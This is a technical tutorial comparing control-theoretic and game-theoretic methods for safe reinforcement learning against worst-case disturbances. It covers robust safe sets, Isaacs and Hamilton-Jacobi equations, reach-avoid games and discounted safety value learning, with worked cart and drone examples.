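# Safe reinforcement learning under worst-case disturbances: control-theoretic and game-theoretic methods compared

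## Safe reinforcement learning and the worst-case disturbance

Reinforcement learning is a way of building controllers for robots, drones, vehicles and other systems. A program tries actions, usually in a simulator, receives a numerical score for each, and adjusts its behaviour to score more. Safe reinforcement learning also requires the controller to avoid harm, such as a fall or a collision. This is harder when forces outside the controller's command affect the system or the simulator is inaccurate. A gust can push a drone, a person can shove a walking robot, and the real friction may differ from the simulated friction. One approach is to assume that these disturbances will be as harmful as physically possible, and to look for a controller that can handle even that case. Control theorists and reinforcement learning researchers have both worked on this problem, but they use different mathematics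 and their guarantees mean different things.

### Rewards, costs and policies

The standard model of reinforcement learning is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states $x$, a set of actions $u$, a probability for each possible next state given the current state and action, and a reward $r$, which is a number the controller receives at each step. For a drone, $x$ might be the position and velocity, and $u$ might be the four motor commands. "Markov" means that the probabilities depend only on the current state and action. A policy $\pi$ is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state.

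Zhao, He and colleagues (2023), in *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning*, state the usual goal as a policy that maximises the expected discounted return:

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\big[\,r(x_0,u_0)+\gamma\,r(x_1,u_1)+\gamma^2\,r(x_2,u_2)+\cdots\big]$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1 and shrinks rewards that come later, which keeps the infinite sum finite. A reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of its undiscounted value when $\gamma=0.99$ and 0.6% when $\gamma=0.95$.

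A constrained MDP adds a cost $c$ at each step and a budget $b$ for the total. The goal is to maximise expected return among policies whose expected total cost is at most $b$. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, attribute the model's popularity to the cost sum having the same form as the reward sum. An algorithm can therefore subtract $\lambda c$ from the reward, learn as before, and raise the weight $\lambda$ whenever the average total cost exceeds $b$.

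### Two meanings of "safe"

In a constrained MDP, a policy is safe if it keeps to its budget on average. Control theorists usually apply a stricter standard, under which the system must never enter a set of failure states. They describe this failure set with a safety margin $g(x)$, a function that is negative exactly in the set. For a mobile robot, $g$ could be the distance from its centre to the nearest obstacle minus its radius. State-wise safety then requires $g(x_t)\ge 0$ at every step $t$. In an example from Zhao and colleagues, a robot holding a glass may let go only when the glass stands on a stable surface, and one mistake is irreversible.

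A policy's average cost can satisfy its limit while individual episodes far exceed it. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) describes a policy that incurs no cost in 90 episodes out of 100 and a cost of 100 in each of the other ten. Its mean cost is 10, which is within a budget of 25, but one episode in ten costs four times the budget. The weight $\lambda$ does not prevent this because its update depends only on the mean, so two policies with the same mean cost receive the same penalty, however that cost is distributed across episodes.

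Tetteh and Fleming also measured the effect, running five standard algorithms on simulated navigation tasks with a cost budget of 25. The mean cost of the worst tenth of episodes was between 4.4 and 18.2 times the budget. These figures need care because eight of the nine reported combinations of algorithm and task also exceeded the budget on average. The exception, CPO on one task, had a mean cost of 19 and a worst-tenth cost of 139, and it barely did the task. It is the clearest measured case of a policy that is safe on average but unsafe in the tail, though it is only one case. The bad episodes in these tests came from ordinary random variation in the layout, not from an adversary.

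Adding up costs over a run can also hide how severe the worst step was. A run with a cost of 0.1 at each of 100 steps totals 10. A run with no cost at 99 steps and a cost of 9 at the other totals 9, so it looks slightly better even though its worst step is ninety times as severe. *Robust Peak-cost Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Mukhopadhyay, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) therefore limits the largest cost along a run instead of the sum. Its algorithm still averages over possible next states, so the quantity it computes equals the true peak only when the system is deterministic. Discounting the sum can hide severe costs even more if they occur late in a run. With $\gamma=0.95$, a crash with a cost of 100 at step 100 adds only 0.6 to the discounted total.

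The two meanings become closer if the cost is 1 when the system fails and 0 otherwise. The expected total cost is then the probability of failure, as *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) points out, provided that a run can fail only once. A budget of 0.01 allows one run in a hundred to fail, and a budget of zero allows none. But even a failure probability of zero applies only to one particular set of transition probabilities, and it may no longer hold if the wind in the field follows a different distribution from the wind in the simulator.

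### One input for everything the controller does not choose

Control theorists deal with this by taking the outside influence out of the probabilities and giving it a name of its own. They write the system as

$$x'=f(x,u,d),\qquad u\in U,\quad d\in D$$

where $x'$ is the next state and $d$ is the disturbance, an input that the controller does not choose. The function $f$ is deterministic, so every surprise enters through $d$. Both inputs have bounds. Motors have a maximum thrust, which fixes $U$, and the designer settles on a disturbance set $D$ that contains every disturbance the guarantee is to cover. Outside $D$ the guarantee promises nothing. In continuous time the same $f$ gives the rate of change of the state, and that is the form in which Ganai, Gao and Herbert (2024), in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning*, set up the problem.

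The disturbance $d$ can represent model error as well as wind or a push. Suppose a designer's model assumes a 1 kg cart, while the real cart may weigh up to 1.2 kg, and the motor can push with up to 12 newtons in either direction. At full push, the model predicts an acceleration of 12 m/s², but the heaviest cart reaches only 10 m/s². The designer can keep the simple model and let $d$ be the discrepancy, with $D=[-2,2]$. Wind that adds or removes up to another 1 m/s² widens the set to $[-3,3]$, and friction or contact forces widen it further in the same way.

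Treating an error in the cart's mass as a disturbance is convenient but overly cautious. A real cart's mass is constant, whereas a disturbance in $[-2,2]$ may jump from one end of the interval to the other at every step. A controller that withstands all such sequences also withstands the wrong mass, but its design accounts for many sequences that a constant mass cannot produce.

Li, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dual Robustness*, also count sensor noise as a disturbance, along with model mismatch and environmental forces. Noise fits this category less well, because a controller with a faulty sensor responds to a state that the system is not in. Bertsekas and Rhodes (1971), in *On the Minimax Reachability of Target Sets and Target Tubes*, found necessary and sufficient conditions for successful control under bounded disturbances when the controller measures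 the state exactly, but only sufficient conditions when the measurements are corrupted. The review *Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2022) likewise separates tampered observations from changed transition probabilities, external forces and corrupted actions.

Researchers now apply the idea to neural network simulators. In *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (2026), a trained disturbance policy shifts the predictions of a learned model of the environment, so $d$ represents possible errors in those predictions.

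Bertsekas and Rhodes gave two reasons to assume the worst case instead of estimating how likely each disturbance is. An engineer often knows the limits of a disturbance without knowing its distribution, and some tolerances "must be met with certainty". A further reason is that convenient distributions can be badly wrong about the sequences that do damage. If a designer models wind as an independent coin flip between full left and full right at each step, ten pushes to the left in a row have a probability of 1 in 1,024, but sustained gusts routinely produce that sequence. When the disturbance comes from another driver or a hostile agent, there may be no fixed distribution, because the other party reacts to the controller.

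The argument against planning for the worst case is that it can make a controller too cautious. A drone that must survive the strongest conceivable gust at every instant will keep far from walls and may never get through a doorway. Ganai and colleagues name excessive caution as a weakness of worst-case safety analysis, and *Robust Reinforcement Learning* criticises worst-case optimisation for the same reason, since it ignores any information the designer has about likelihood. The drone controller in *Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning with Reduced Conservativeness* (2026) estimates the disturbance during flight and recomputes what is safe, rather than assuming a fixed maximum. That seems a sensible compromise, though the safety guarantee then depends on the estimate.

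### A game against the disturbance

To guarantee an outcome for every disturbance in $D$, it is enough to guarantee it against an opponent who picks the most harmful one. Bertsekas and Rhodes called this opponent "Nature". It is now usually called the adversary, and it may be a device in a proof or an actual neural network in training. The two players are in a zero-sum game, in which the controller maximises a payoff and the adversary minimises it. The payoff can be the total reward or the smallest safety margin along the run.

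A game needs an order of moves. In Bertsekas and Rhodes's version Nature picks the starting state, the controller picks $u$, Nature picks $d$, and so on in alternation, each player knowing all earlier choices. For a single step, the controller can then secure

$$\max_{u\in U}\ \min_{d\in D}\ g\big(f(x,u,d)\big)$$

The expression is read from left to right, so the controller commits to $u$ first, and the adversary sees $u$ before choosing $d$. This order matters. For example, suppose the next state is $x'=x+u+d$, with $u$ between −1 and 1 and $d$ between −0.5 and 0.5, and the margin is $g(x)=1-|x|$. Start at $x=0$. If the adversary moves second, the controller's best choice is $u=0$, the adversary pushes by 0.5 in either direction, and the margin is 0.5. If the controller moved second, it would see the push and cancel it, making the margin 1.

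Assuming that the adversary sees the controller's action $u$ is pessimistic, since real wind does not respond to motor commands. The assumption is safe, because a policy that withstands this adversary also withstands one who knows less. Recent work often makes it directly. In *Synthesis and Deployment of Maximal Robust Control Barrier Functions* (2026), for example, the network that chooses the disturbance takes both the state and the controller's action as input. Other work, such as *Taming the Adversary* (2026), lets the players move at the same time, in which case a player may need to randomise, as in rock-paper-scissors. The later comparison of the two approaches covers how the order of moves affects the final guarantee.

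Over many steps, state-wise safety against a disturbance set means that a single policy keeps the margin nonnegative for every sequence of disturbances in $D$. Requiring only that each sequence of disturbances has some sequence of actions that avoids failure is weaker, because it lets the controller know the future. If the state in the example above had to stay within 0.4 of zero, a controller that knew $d$ in advance could easily keep it there, but without that knowledge it could not guarantee this for even one step. The policy can still react to past disturbances through their effect on the state, but it has to commit to each action before the next disturbance arrives.

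### Where the two approaches come from

The control-theoretic line goes back to Rufus Isaacs, a mathematician at the RAND Corporation in the early 1950s. He studied pursuit problems, asking whether a missile can catch an aircraft when both steer as well as they can. According to the extracts in MacTutor's *Reviews of Isaacs' Differential Games*, Isaacs coined the term "differential game" in 1951, set out the theory in RAND memoranda in 1954–55, and published the book in 1965. In its preface, he treats control theory as the special case with one player and notes that adding an opponent turns a control problem into a game.

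Isaacs distinguished games of degree, whose payoff lies on a continuous scale, from games of kind, which have only two outcomes, such as capture or escape. The solution to a game of kind is a boundary, called the barrier, between the states from which one player can force a win and the states from which the other can. If failure replaces capture and wind replaces the pursuer, the barrier encloses the states that a controller can keep safe. The recursive equation for such games now bears Isaacs's name.

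In 1971, Bertsekas and Rhodes brought the adversarial view to discrete-time control. In *Infinite-Time Reachability of State-Space Regions by Using Feedback Control*, Bertsekas (1972) asked when a controller can keep an uncertain system inside a region forever, and observed that answering this requires knowing the set of possible disturbances but not their probabilities. Viability theory, which Jean-Pierre Aubin did much to develop, studies the same kind of region in a more general setting. A related method from robust control in the 1980s, H-infinity control, minimises a system's sensitivity to the most harmful disturbance. *Robust Reinforcement Learning* describes how this problem is also a game between controller and disturbance.

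The other line starts with the game theorist Lloyd Shapley's *Stochastic Games* (1953), which considers two players who repeatedly choose actions simultaneously. The next state is drawn at random from probabilities that depend on both choices. The game has some chance of stopping in every round, which has the same effect on expected total payoffs as a discount factor. Shapley proved that such a zero-sum game has a definite value, and that both players have optimal strategies that depend only on the current state. Solan and Vieille (2015), in *Stochastic games*, call Shapley's model the first general dynamic model of a game. With only one player, the model is an MDP. Operations researchers later added an opponent to the MDP who instead chooses the transition probabilities from an uncertainty set, and named the resulting method robust dynamic programming.

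The two lines give a designer different guarantees. For a drone that carries parcels down a windy corridor, a researcher in Isaacs's line computes a region of positions and velocities from which some policy keeps the drone off the walls, whatever the wind does within $D$. The region doesn't measure how fast the parcels arrive. A researcher in Shapley's line computes a bound on the expected cost, for instance at most 3, under the least favourable transition probabilities in the uncertainty set. The same calculation can cover delivery times and give rare events less weight than common ones, but a policy with an expected cost of 3 may still crash the drone. Before choosing an algorithm, the designer has to decide whether the guarantee should be about a set of states or a worst-case expected value.

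## Which states can be kept safe for ever

A cart rolling at 2 m/s towards a wall half a metre away has not crashed yet. But if its brakes can take off only 1 m/s every second, it needs 2 metres to stop and will hit the wall whatever the controller does. A nonnegative margin $g(x)$ is therefore not enough to call a state safe. The maximal robust safe set leaves out such doomed states. It contains $x$ if some policy $\pi$, starting there, avoids failure for ever against every sequence of disturbances in $D$:

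$$\Omega^*=\{\,x:\ \exists\,\pi\ \ \forall\, d_0,d_1,\ldots\in D\ \ \forall\, t\ge 0,\ \ g(x_t)\ge 0\,\}$$

The policy comes first in this formula, so the disturbance still has the advantage of moving second. A particular policy usually keeps only some of the states in $\Omega^*$ safe. *Robust Safe Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial Disturbances* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2023) defines a separate safe set for each policy, and each of these sets lies inside $\Omega^*$.

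### Removing states until nothing changes

The set can be computed by elimination. Start with $S_0$, all states that have not failed. Remove every state from which the controller has no good action, meaning that for each $u$ the adversary has some $d$ that takes the next state out of $S_0$. Some of the remaining states may have depended on those that have just gone, so the test has to run again on what is left:

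$$S_{n+1}=\{\,x\in S_n:\ \exists\,u\in U\ \ \forall\,d\in D,\ \ f(x,u,d)\in S_n\,\}$$

$S_n$ contains the states that the controller can keep safe for $n$ steps. Once a round removes no states, the controller can keep the system in the remaining set for ever.

Bertsekas and Rhodes worked out this recursion for a fixed number of steps, going backwards from the final time. In their systems the disturbance adds to the next state, so each round first shrinks the current set to leave room for the largest disturbance, then finds the states from which some control reaches the shrunken set.

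In the example system $x'=2x+u+d$, with $|u|\le 1$, $|d|\le 0.5$ and failure when $|x|>2$, any deviation from zero doubles at every step unless the controller counteracts it. Shrinking $[-2,2]$ by 0.5 at each end to allow for the disturbance leaves $[-1.5,1.5]$. The controller can bring $2x$ into that interval if $|2x|\le 2.5$, so the first round keeps the states with $|x|\le 1.25$. The second round lowers the bound to 0.875 and the third to 0.6875. After $n$ rounds it is $0.5+1.5/2^n$, which approaches 0.5. Inside $[-0.5,0.5]$ the controller can choose $u=-2x$, which leaves $x'=d$. Without a disturbance the limit would be $[-1,1]$, so the disturbance halves the safe set.

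If the disturbance can reach 0.6 instead of 0.5, the bounds after the first four rounds are 1.2, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5. The fifth round removes everything, because an interval that extends only 0.5 on either side of zero cannot absorb a disturbance of 0.6. Raising the disturbance bound by a fifth leaves no safe states, so the safe set can depend heavily on the choice of $D$.

In *Infinite Time Reachability*, Bertsekas extended the recursion to an unlimited number of steps. A controller can hold the system in a set for ever, from every starting point in it, exactly when a round of elimination leaves the set unchanged. The largest such set is $\Omega^*$, and a single policy that depends only on the current state can keep the system in it from every starting point. Bertsekas also found that the rounds can converge to a set larger than $\Omega^*$. This happens, for example, if in some state the controller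 picks any whole number $n$ and the system fails after $n$ steps. The controller can survive any finite number of steps, so no round removes this state, but every choice eventually leads to failure. Bertsekas excludes such cases with a compactness condition, which holds, for instance, when the disturbance is added to a continuous function of $x$ and $u$, and the sets of non-failing states and available controls are closed and bounded. With finitely many states and controls, as in a computer, the elimination ends after finitely many rounds.

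Viability theory handles continuous time, where there is no next step to test, by testing directions of motion. Aubin (1987), in *Viability Tubes and the Target Problem*, applied the theory to target problems, and his book *Viability Theory* (1991) defines discriminating domains. At every point on the edge of such a set, the player who wants to stay inside can answer each move of the opponent so that the velocity does not point outwards. Cardaliaguet (1994), in *A Differential Game with One Target and Two Players*, proved that every closed set contains a largest discriminating domain, possibly empty, which he called the discriminating kernel. The player who wants to stay inside can win from any state in the kernel, and the opponent can win from any state outside it.

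*Some algorithms for differential games with two players and one target* (Cardaliaguet, Quincampoix and Saint-Pierre, 1994) gives algorithms that compute the kernel without simulating any trajectories. One finds edge points that fail the direction test and removes a ball around each, with a radius that depends on how fast the opponent can force the state outwards. Another replaces continuous time with short steps and slightly enlarges the set of possible next states to cover the error. Its result always contains the true kernel and converges to it as the steps shrink. This error undermines a safety guarantee, because a set that is slightly too large includes some states that cannot be kept safe.

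### The safety value function

Elimination only sorts states into safe and unsafe. The safety value function also measures how much margin the controller can keep:

$$V(x)=\max_{\pi}\ \min_{d_0,d_1,\ldots}\ \min_{t\ge 0}\ g(x_t)$$

The smallest margin over a whole run is either the margin now or the smallest margin from the next step on, whichever is lower. Neither player can change the margin now. From the next state $x'$ on, the best guarantee is $V(x')$, and the two players choose $x'$ between them, the controller moving first. Putting these together gives the Isaacs equation in discrete time:

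$$V(x)=\min\Big\{\,g(x),\ \max_{u\in U}\ \min_{d\in D}\ V\big(f(x,u,d)\big)\Big\}$$

The corresponding equation in ordinary reinforcement learning adds the current reward to the value of the next state. This equation instead takes the minimum of the current safety margin and the value of the next state, so a good margin later cannot make up for a failure now.

The maximal robust safe set is exactly the set of states with $V(x)\ge 0$. If $V(x)\ge 0$, then $g(x)\ge 0$ and the controller has an action that ensures $V(x')\ge 0$ for every $d\in D$. The same is true at $x'$, so the controller can keep the system safe for ever. If $V(x)<0$, then by the definition of $V$, for every policy, some sequence of disturbances makes the margin negative.

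The equation has other solutions too. If $g$ never falls below −10, the constant function $V=-10$ satisfies it and marks no state as safe. Any solution is trustworthy where it is nonnegative, by the argument just given, but it may miss safe states. To get the right one, set $V_0=g$ and apply the right-hand side of the equation repeatedly. Each $V_n$ is nonnegative exactly on $S_n$, so this calculation repeats the elimination while keeping track of the margins. (Learning algorithms usually add a discount factor to remove the unwanted solutions, which changes $V$ somewhat.)

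In the doubling example, with $g(x)=2-|x|$, the state $x=0.5$ has a value of 1.5, since the controller can keep $|x|$ at or below 0.5 for ever. At $x=0.51$, the excess of 0.01 doubles at every step even when the controller opposes it fully. The guaranteed margin is 0.22 over seven steps but −1.06 over eight. A designer who tested this state in seven-step simulations, even against the worst disturbance, would wrongly conclude that it was safe.

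### Continuous time

For a system whose state changes at the rate $f(x,u,d)$, the recursion becomes a partial differential equation. Mitchell, Bayen and Tomlin (2005), in *A Time-Dependent Hamilton–Jacobi Formulation of Reachable Sets for Continuous Dynamic Games*, count time up to zero, so that $t$ is negative and $V(x,t)$ is the smallest margin the controller can guarantee between $t$ and 0. The Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs equation for this function is

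$$\frac{\partial V}{\partial t}+\min\Big\{0,\ \max_{u\in U}\ \min_{d\in D}\ \nabla V\cdot f(x,u,d)\Big\}=0,\qquad V(x,0)=g(x)$$

The gradient $\nabla V$ points in the direction in which $V$ rises fastest, so $\nabla V\cdot f$ is the rate at which $V$ changes along the motion. A solver starts from $g$ at time zero and works backwards. As the horizon grows, $V$ falls wherever the adversary can force it down and stays the same elsewhere. Without the minimum with zero, only the margin at the final moment would count, so a cart that passed through the failure set and left it before then would be counted as safe. Mitchell and colleagues' proof prevents this by giving the adversary an extra input that can freeze the system as soon as failure occurs.

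When both players act at every instant, it is harder to define what each player knows. Mitchell and colleagues let the adversary use any non-anticipative strategy, a rule that may respond to past and present values of the control signal but not to future ones. If two control signals are identical until noon, the adversary's responses to them must also be identical until noon. This gives the adversary slightly more information than a controller that sees only the state, and any resulting error is on the cautious side.

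For many systems, letting the controller see the disturbance makes no difference to which states can be kept safe. Isaacs's condition requires $\max_u\min_d$ and $\min_d\max_u$ of $\nabla V\cdot f$ to be equal, and it holds whenever control and disturbance enter through separate terms, such as a motor force plus a wind force. Cardaliaguet's kernel, in which the avoiding player responds to the opponent, then coincides with the leadership kernel, the set for the opposite order of moves. There are isolated exceptions to the claim that seeing the disturbance makes no difference. *Remarks and Errata*, a 2019 note on such games, describes a system with $\dot x=(1+|x|)\,d+u$, where both inputs lie in $[-1,1]$ and the state must stay within 1 of zero. At $x=0$, a controller that sees $d$ can cancel it for ever, but one that sees only the state and the time cannot, and once the state has left zero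 the disturbance is stronger than the control. The kernel therefore contains $x=0$ even though no ordinary feedback policy is safe there.

The solution of the equation usually has kinks. A robot midway between two walls can have two equally good escape routes, and the slope of $V$ changes abruptly there, so the gradient in the equation does not exist at that point. Many wrong functions satisfy the equation everywhere except at their kinks, so the kinks need a condition of their own. In the theory of viscosity solutions, smooth functions that touch the graph of $V$ from above or below at a kink must have slopes that satisfy the equation as inequalities. Only the value of the game satisfies this condition everywhere.

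Two decades later, Hirsch, McEneaney and colleagues (2026) found, in *An Update to the Level Set Theorems in Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, that Mitchell and colleagues' theorem linking this function to the safe set needs another condition. For each state and control, the velocities that the disturbance can produce must form a convex set. In their counterexample, a vehicle moves forward at constant speed towards a point obstacle straight ahead, with sideways velocity $u+d$. If $d$ can be only +1 or −1, the adversary can bring the vehicle as close to the obstacle as it likes by switching rapidly between the two values, so the value function is zero, but the controller can always avoid a collision. The problem affects only states with $V=0$, and Hirsch and colleagues do not think practitioners need to worry about it. They also count states with $g=0$ as failures, so their safe set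 contains the states with $V>0$ rather than $V\ge 0$.

### A cart that has to stop in time

The double integrator models a cart on a straight track with position $x$ and velocity $v$, where $\dot x=v$ and $\dot v=u+d$. The control $u$ is between $-1$ and $1$, the disturbance $d$ is between $-0.5$ and $0.5$, and the cart fails if $|x|$ or $|v|$ exceeds 2. The non-failing states form a square of area 16.

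With the cart moving right, the most dangerous disturbance pushes it right. Full braking then slows the cart by only $1-0.5=0.5$ per second. A cart that brakes at a constant rate $b$ travels $v^2/(2b)$ before it stops, so the disturbance doubles the stopping distance from $v^2/2$ to $v^2$. A state with $v\ge 0$ is safe if the cart can stop before the end of the track:

$$x+v^2\le 2$$

For a cart moving left, the condition is $-x+v^2\le 2$. At $x=0$ the highest safe speed is $\sqrt 2$, about 1.41, whereas it would be 2 without a disturbance. Integrating the highest safe speed $\sqrt{2-x}$ from $x=-2$ to $x=2$ gives $16/3$. Doubling this to include leftward motion gives a total safe area of about 10.7, compared with 13.3 without a disturbance.

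The state $x=1$, $v=1.2$ is in the safe set for still air but not in the one for the worst disturbance. In still air the cart stops at 1.72. Against the worst disturbance it would not stop until 2.44, which is past the end of the track, so it hits the end at a speed of about 0.66.

The curve $x+v^2=2$ is a barrier in Isaacs's sense. The quantity $x+v^2$ changes at the rate $v+2v(u+d)$, which equals $v-v=0$ under full braking and the worst disturbance. The controller can therefore prevent the state from crossing the curve outwards, and the adversary can prevent it from crossing back in. Cardaliaguet proved that the boundary of the kernel has nearly this property even when it is not smooth. The controller has to brake fully at the barrier, but well inside the kernel it can apply any control, and safety filters use this freedom.

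| Largest disturbance | Worst-case braking | Stopping distance | Top safe speed at $x=0$ | Safe area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | $v^2/2$ | 2 | 13.3 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | $v^2$ | 1.41 | 10.7 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | $5v^2$ | 0.63 | 4.8 |
| above 1 | none | infinite | none | 0 |

If the disturbance bound is above 1, no state is safe, because the disturbance can accelerate the cart to the right whatever the controller does. With a bound of 1.2, a cart at rest in the middle of the track leaves it within 4.5 seconds. At exactly 1, the controller can hold a resting cart still only if it observes the disturbance before choosing its command. These figures assume that the controller reacts continuously. A controller that updates its command only at intervals has a slightly different safe set.

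### Reaching a target without failing first

A controller often has to get somewhere as well as avoid failure. In a reach-avoid game it wins if the state enters a target set before it enters the failure set. Let $\ell(x)$ be nonnegative exactly in the target. The payoff of a run is then

$$\max_{\tau\ge 0}\ \min\Big\{\ell(x_\tau),\ \min_{s\le\tau} g(x_s)\Big\}$$

which is nonnegative if at some time $\tau$ the system is in the target and has not failed on the way. Separating the present step from the rest, as before, gives

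$$V(x)=\min\Big\{g(x),\ \max\big\{\ell(x),\ \max_{u\in U}\min_{d\in D}V(f(x,u,d))\big\}\Big\}$$

This time the calculation starts with the non-failing states in the target and adds states instead of removing them. Suppose $x'=x+u+d$ with $|u|\le 1$ and $|d|\le 0.5$, the target is $|x|\le 0.5$, and states with $|x|>2$ are failures. The first three rounds extend the set to $|x|\le 1$, $|x|\le 1.5$ and $|x|\le 2$, because the controller can guarantee moving the state only 0.5 closer to the target per step. If the target is $|x|\le 0.4$, the first round adds nothing, because the target is narrower than the disturbance's range and the controller cannot guarantee reaching it from any state outside.

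Margellos and Lygeros (2011), in *Hamilton–Jacobi Formulation for Reach–Avoid Differential Games*, proved that the continuous-time value function of this game is continuous. Standard numerical methods need this continuity, but the value function in earlier formulations could have jumps. Fisac, Chen and colleagues (2014), in *Reach-Avoid Problems with Time-Varying Dynamics, Targets and Constraints*, extended the method to moving targets and obstacles without adding time as a state variable.

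The reach-avoid payoff does not depend on what happens after the system reaches the target. Suppose the cart's target is $|x|\le 0.5$. A cart that enters at a speed of 1.2 needs a distance of 1.44 to stop against the worst disturbance, but the target is only 1 long, so the cart leaves at the other end. Chenevert, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Reach-Avoid-Stay Problems*, solve this in two stages. They first compute the states inside the target where the controller can stay for ever, then use that smaller set as the target of the reach-avoid game. For the cart, this limits the speed at the near edge to 1. They prove that, with exact calculations, the two stages find every state from which the controller can arrive safely and remain.

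### Why grids stop at about six dimensions

The usual way to solve these equations is to lay a grid over the state space, store $V$ at every grid point and update the values until they settle. This is accurate on small problems. Mitchell and colleagues tested their solver on a pursuit game between two identical vehicles, which has three state variables and a known solution. Measured at about 240,000 points on the true boundary, the average error was less than 3% of a grid cell and the largest was about one cell. The computed boundary can be off in either direction, so a careful designer would leave a margin of a cell or more. Mitchell and colleagues also applied the method to about 1,600 cases from air traffic records in northern California and Nevada. It detected every potential conflict between aircraft and raised three false alarms.

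The difficulty is the number of grid points. With 100 points along each dimension and four bytes per value, a three-dimensional problem takes 4 megabytes, a four-dimensional one 400 megabytes, a five-dimensional one 40 gigabytes and a six-dimensional one 4 terabytes. A coarser grid of 30 points per dimension reduces the six-dimensional problem to about 3 gigabytes, but its much larger cells lead to larger errors. Halving the grid spacing in six dimensions multiplies the storage by 64 and the computing time by about 128, since the solver must also take shorter time steps.

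In 2005 Mitchell and colleagues could solve problems with up to three dimensions interactively, and found four or five slow but feasible. Ganai and colleagues put the practical limit at six in 2024. Graphics processors speed up the computation, and *Online Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop* (2026) presents a solver that runs on one in real time. But at 100 grid points per dimension, a machine with a hundred times the speed and memory can handle only one more dimension. A drone's position, velocity, orientation and rotation rates make up 12 dimensions. For the 36-dimensional simulated quadruped in *Synthesis and Deployment of Maximal Robust Control Barrier Functions*, a grid with only two points per dimension would have about 69 billion points.

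The limit on the number of state variables also makes it harder to describe a disturbance realistically. Margellos and Lygeros computed the set of states from which an underwater vehicle could reach a target despite a current. The set was larger when they limited how fast the current could turn than when they let it change direction instantly, but they then had to add the current's direction as a fourth state variable. Modelling a cart's constant mass as a state variable instead of a disturbance likewise removes unnecessary caution but adds a dimension.

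For problems with suitable structure, Mitchell and colleagues suggest projecting a large system onto several smaller ones. This can only enlarge the computed unsafe set, so the result is conservative. Ganai and colleagues cite examples of reachability analysis in up to ten dimensions. For larger systems, researchers have mostly replaced the grid with a neural network trained to approximate $V$. This avoids storing a value for every grid point but makes the safe set an estimate.

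## Learning the safety value against a trained adversary

To train a neural network to approximate the safety value, a program runs the robot in a simulator and adjusts the network at the states the robot visits, usually by temporal-difference learning. After each step from $x$ to $x'$, the program computes a target for $V(x)$ from the current estimate of $V(x')$ and moves $V(x)$ part of the way towards it. Errors in the estimate tend to shrink with repeated updates when the rewards are ordinary discounted ones, but they may not shrink at all with the Isaacs equation.

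### Why the Isaacs equation needs a discount

Suppose a cart is parked at a safety margin of 1, nothing can move it, and the network's initial estimate of its value is −3. The next state is the same as the current one, so the Isaacs equation gives $\min\{1,-3\}=-3$, and the estimate stays wrong by 4 however often the program updates it. A grid solver avoids this by starting from $V=g$, but that doesn't protect a network, because errors during training can push its estimate below the true value at any time.

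The underlying problem is that applying the right-hand side of the Isaacs equation as an update is not a contraction. An operator is a contraction if applying it to any two functions shrinks the largest difference between them by at least a fixed factor. Two functions that lie below $g$ and differ by exactly 1 everywhere still differ by 1 after the update.

Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging hamilton-jacobi safety analysis and reinforcement learning*, repaired this by mixing a share of the current margin into every update. They used the repaired equation to learn safe sets for simulated systems with up to 18 state dimensions. Their equation had no disturbance. With an adversary added, it becomes

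$$V(x)=(1-\gamma)\,g(x)+\gamma\min\Big\{g(x),\ \max_{u\in U}\min_{d\in D}V\big(f(x,u,d)\big)\Big\}$$

where $\gamma$ is a discount factor. For the parked cart with $\gamma=0.9$, the first full update gives $0.1\times 1+0.9\times(-3)=-2.6$. The error falls from 4 to 3.6, then to 3.24, and the estimate turns positive after 14 updates. With $\gamma=0.99$ this takes 138 updates.

The proof that the new right-hand side, written $T_\gamma[V]$, is a contraction takes only a few lines. Let $V$ and $W$ be two functions that differ by at most $\varepsilon$ at every state. The term $(1-\gamma)g(x)$ is the same for both and cancels. For each $u$ and $d$, the values at the next state differ by at most $\varepsilon$. Taking the minimum over $d$, the maximum over $u$ and the minimum with $g(x)$ cannot increase that difference, and the factor $\gamma$ then shrinks it:

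$$\max_x\big|T_\gamma[V](x)-T_\gamma[W](x)\big|\ \le\ \gamma\,\max_x\big|V(x)-W(x)\big|$$

The equation therefore has exactly one solution, $V_\gamma$, and repeated updates approach it from any starting point. Li and colleagues state in *Robust Safe Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial Disturbances* that $V_\gamma(x)$ tends to the true safety value $V(x)$ as $\gamma$ goes to 1.

### Discounting makes some doomed states look safe

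For any fixed $\gamma$ below 1, the solution is too optimistic. The discount can be read as ending the run after each step with probability $1-\gamma$, so a distant failure may never happen. In a chain of states where neither player has any choice and the margin is 1, then 0.5, then −0.1 forever, all three states are unsafe.

| State | Margin | True value | $V_\gamma$, $\gamma=0.9$ | $V_\gamma$, $\gamma=0.99$ |
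|---|---|---|---|---|
| first | 1 | −0.1 | +0.064 | −0.083 |
| second | 0.5 | −0.1 | −0.04 | −0.094 |
| third | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 |

With $\gamma=0.9$, the second state has the value $0.1\times 0.5+0.9\times(-0.1)=-0.04$ and the first has $0.1\times 1+0.9\times(-0.04)=0.064$. The first state's value is positive even though failure is unavoidable from that state. The value becomes negative, as it should be, once $\gamma$ exceeds about 0.94.

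Discounting never underestimates the safety value. The true value $V$ never exceeds the current margin, so replacing a share of $V$ with the margin cannot lower it. Hence $T_\gamma[V]\ge V$, and repeating the update gives $V_\gamma\ge V$ everywhere. The discounted safe set therefore contains every truly safe state, and possibly some unsafe ones.

How far ahead the discounted value can detect a failure depends on $\gamma$ and on the scale of the margin. If the margin is 1 for $k$ steps and −0.1 from then on, the value of the first state is $1-1.1\gamma^k$. With $\gamma=0.99$ this is negative only for failures up to 9 steps away, and with $\gamma=0.999$ up to 95. At 0.005 seconds per step, 95 steps last less than half a second. If the designer rescales the margin to −1 after failure, the value with $\gamma=0.99$ is negative for failures up to 68 steps away. Without discounting, this rescaling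 would not change which states count as safe.

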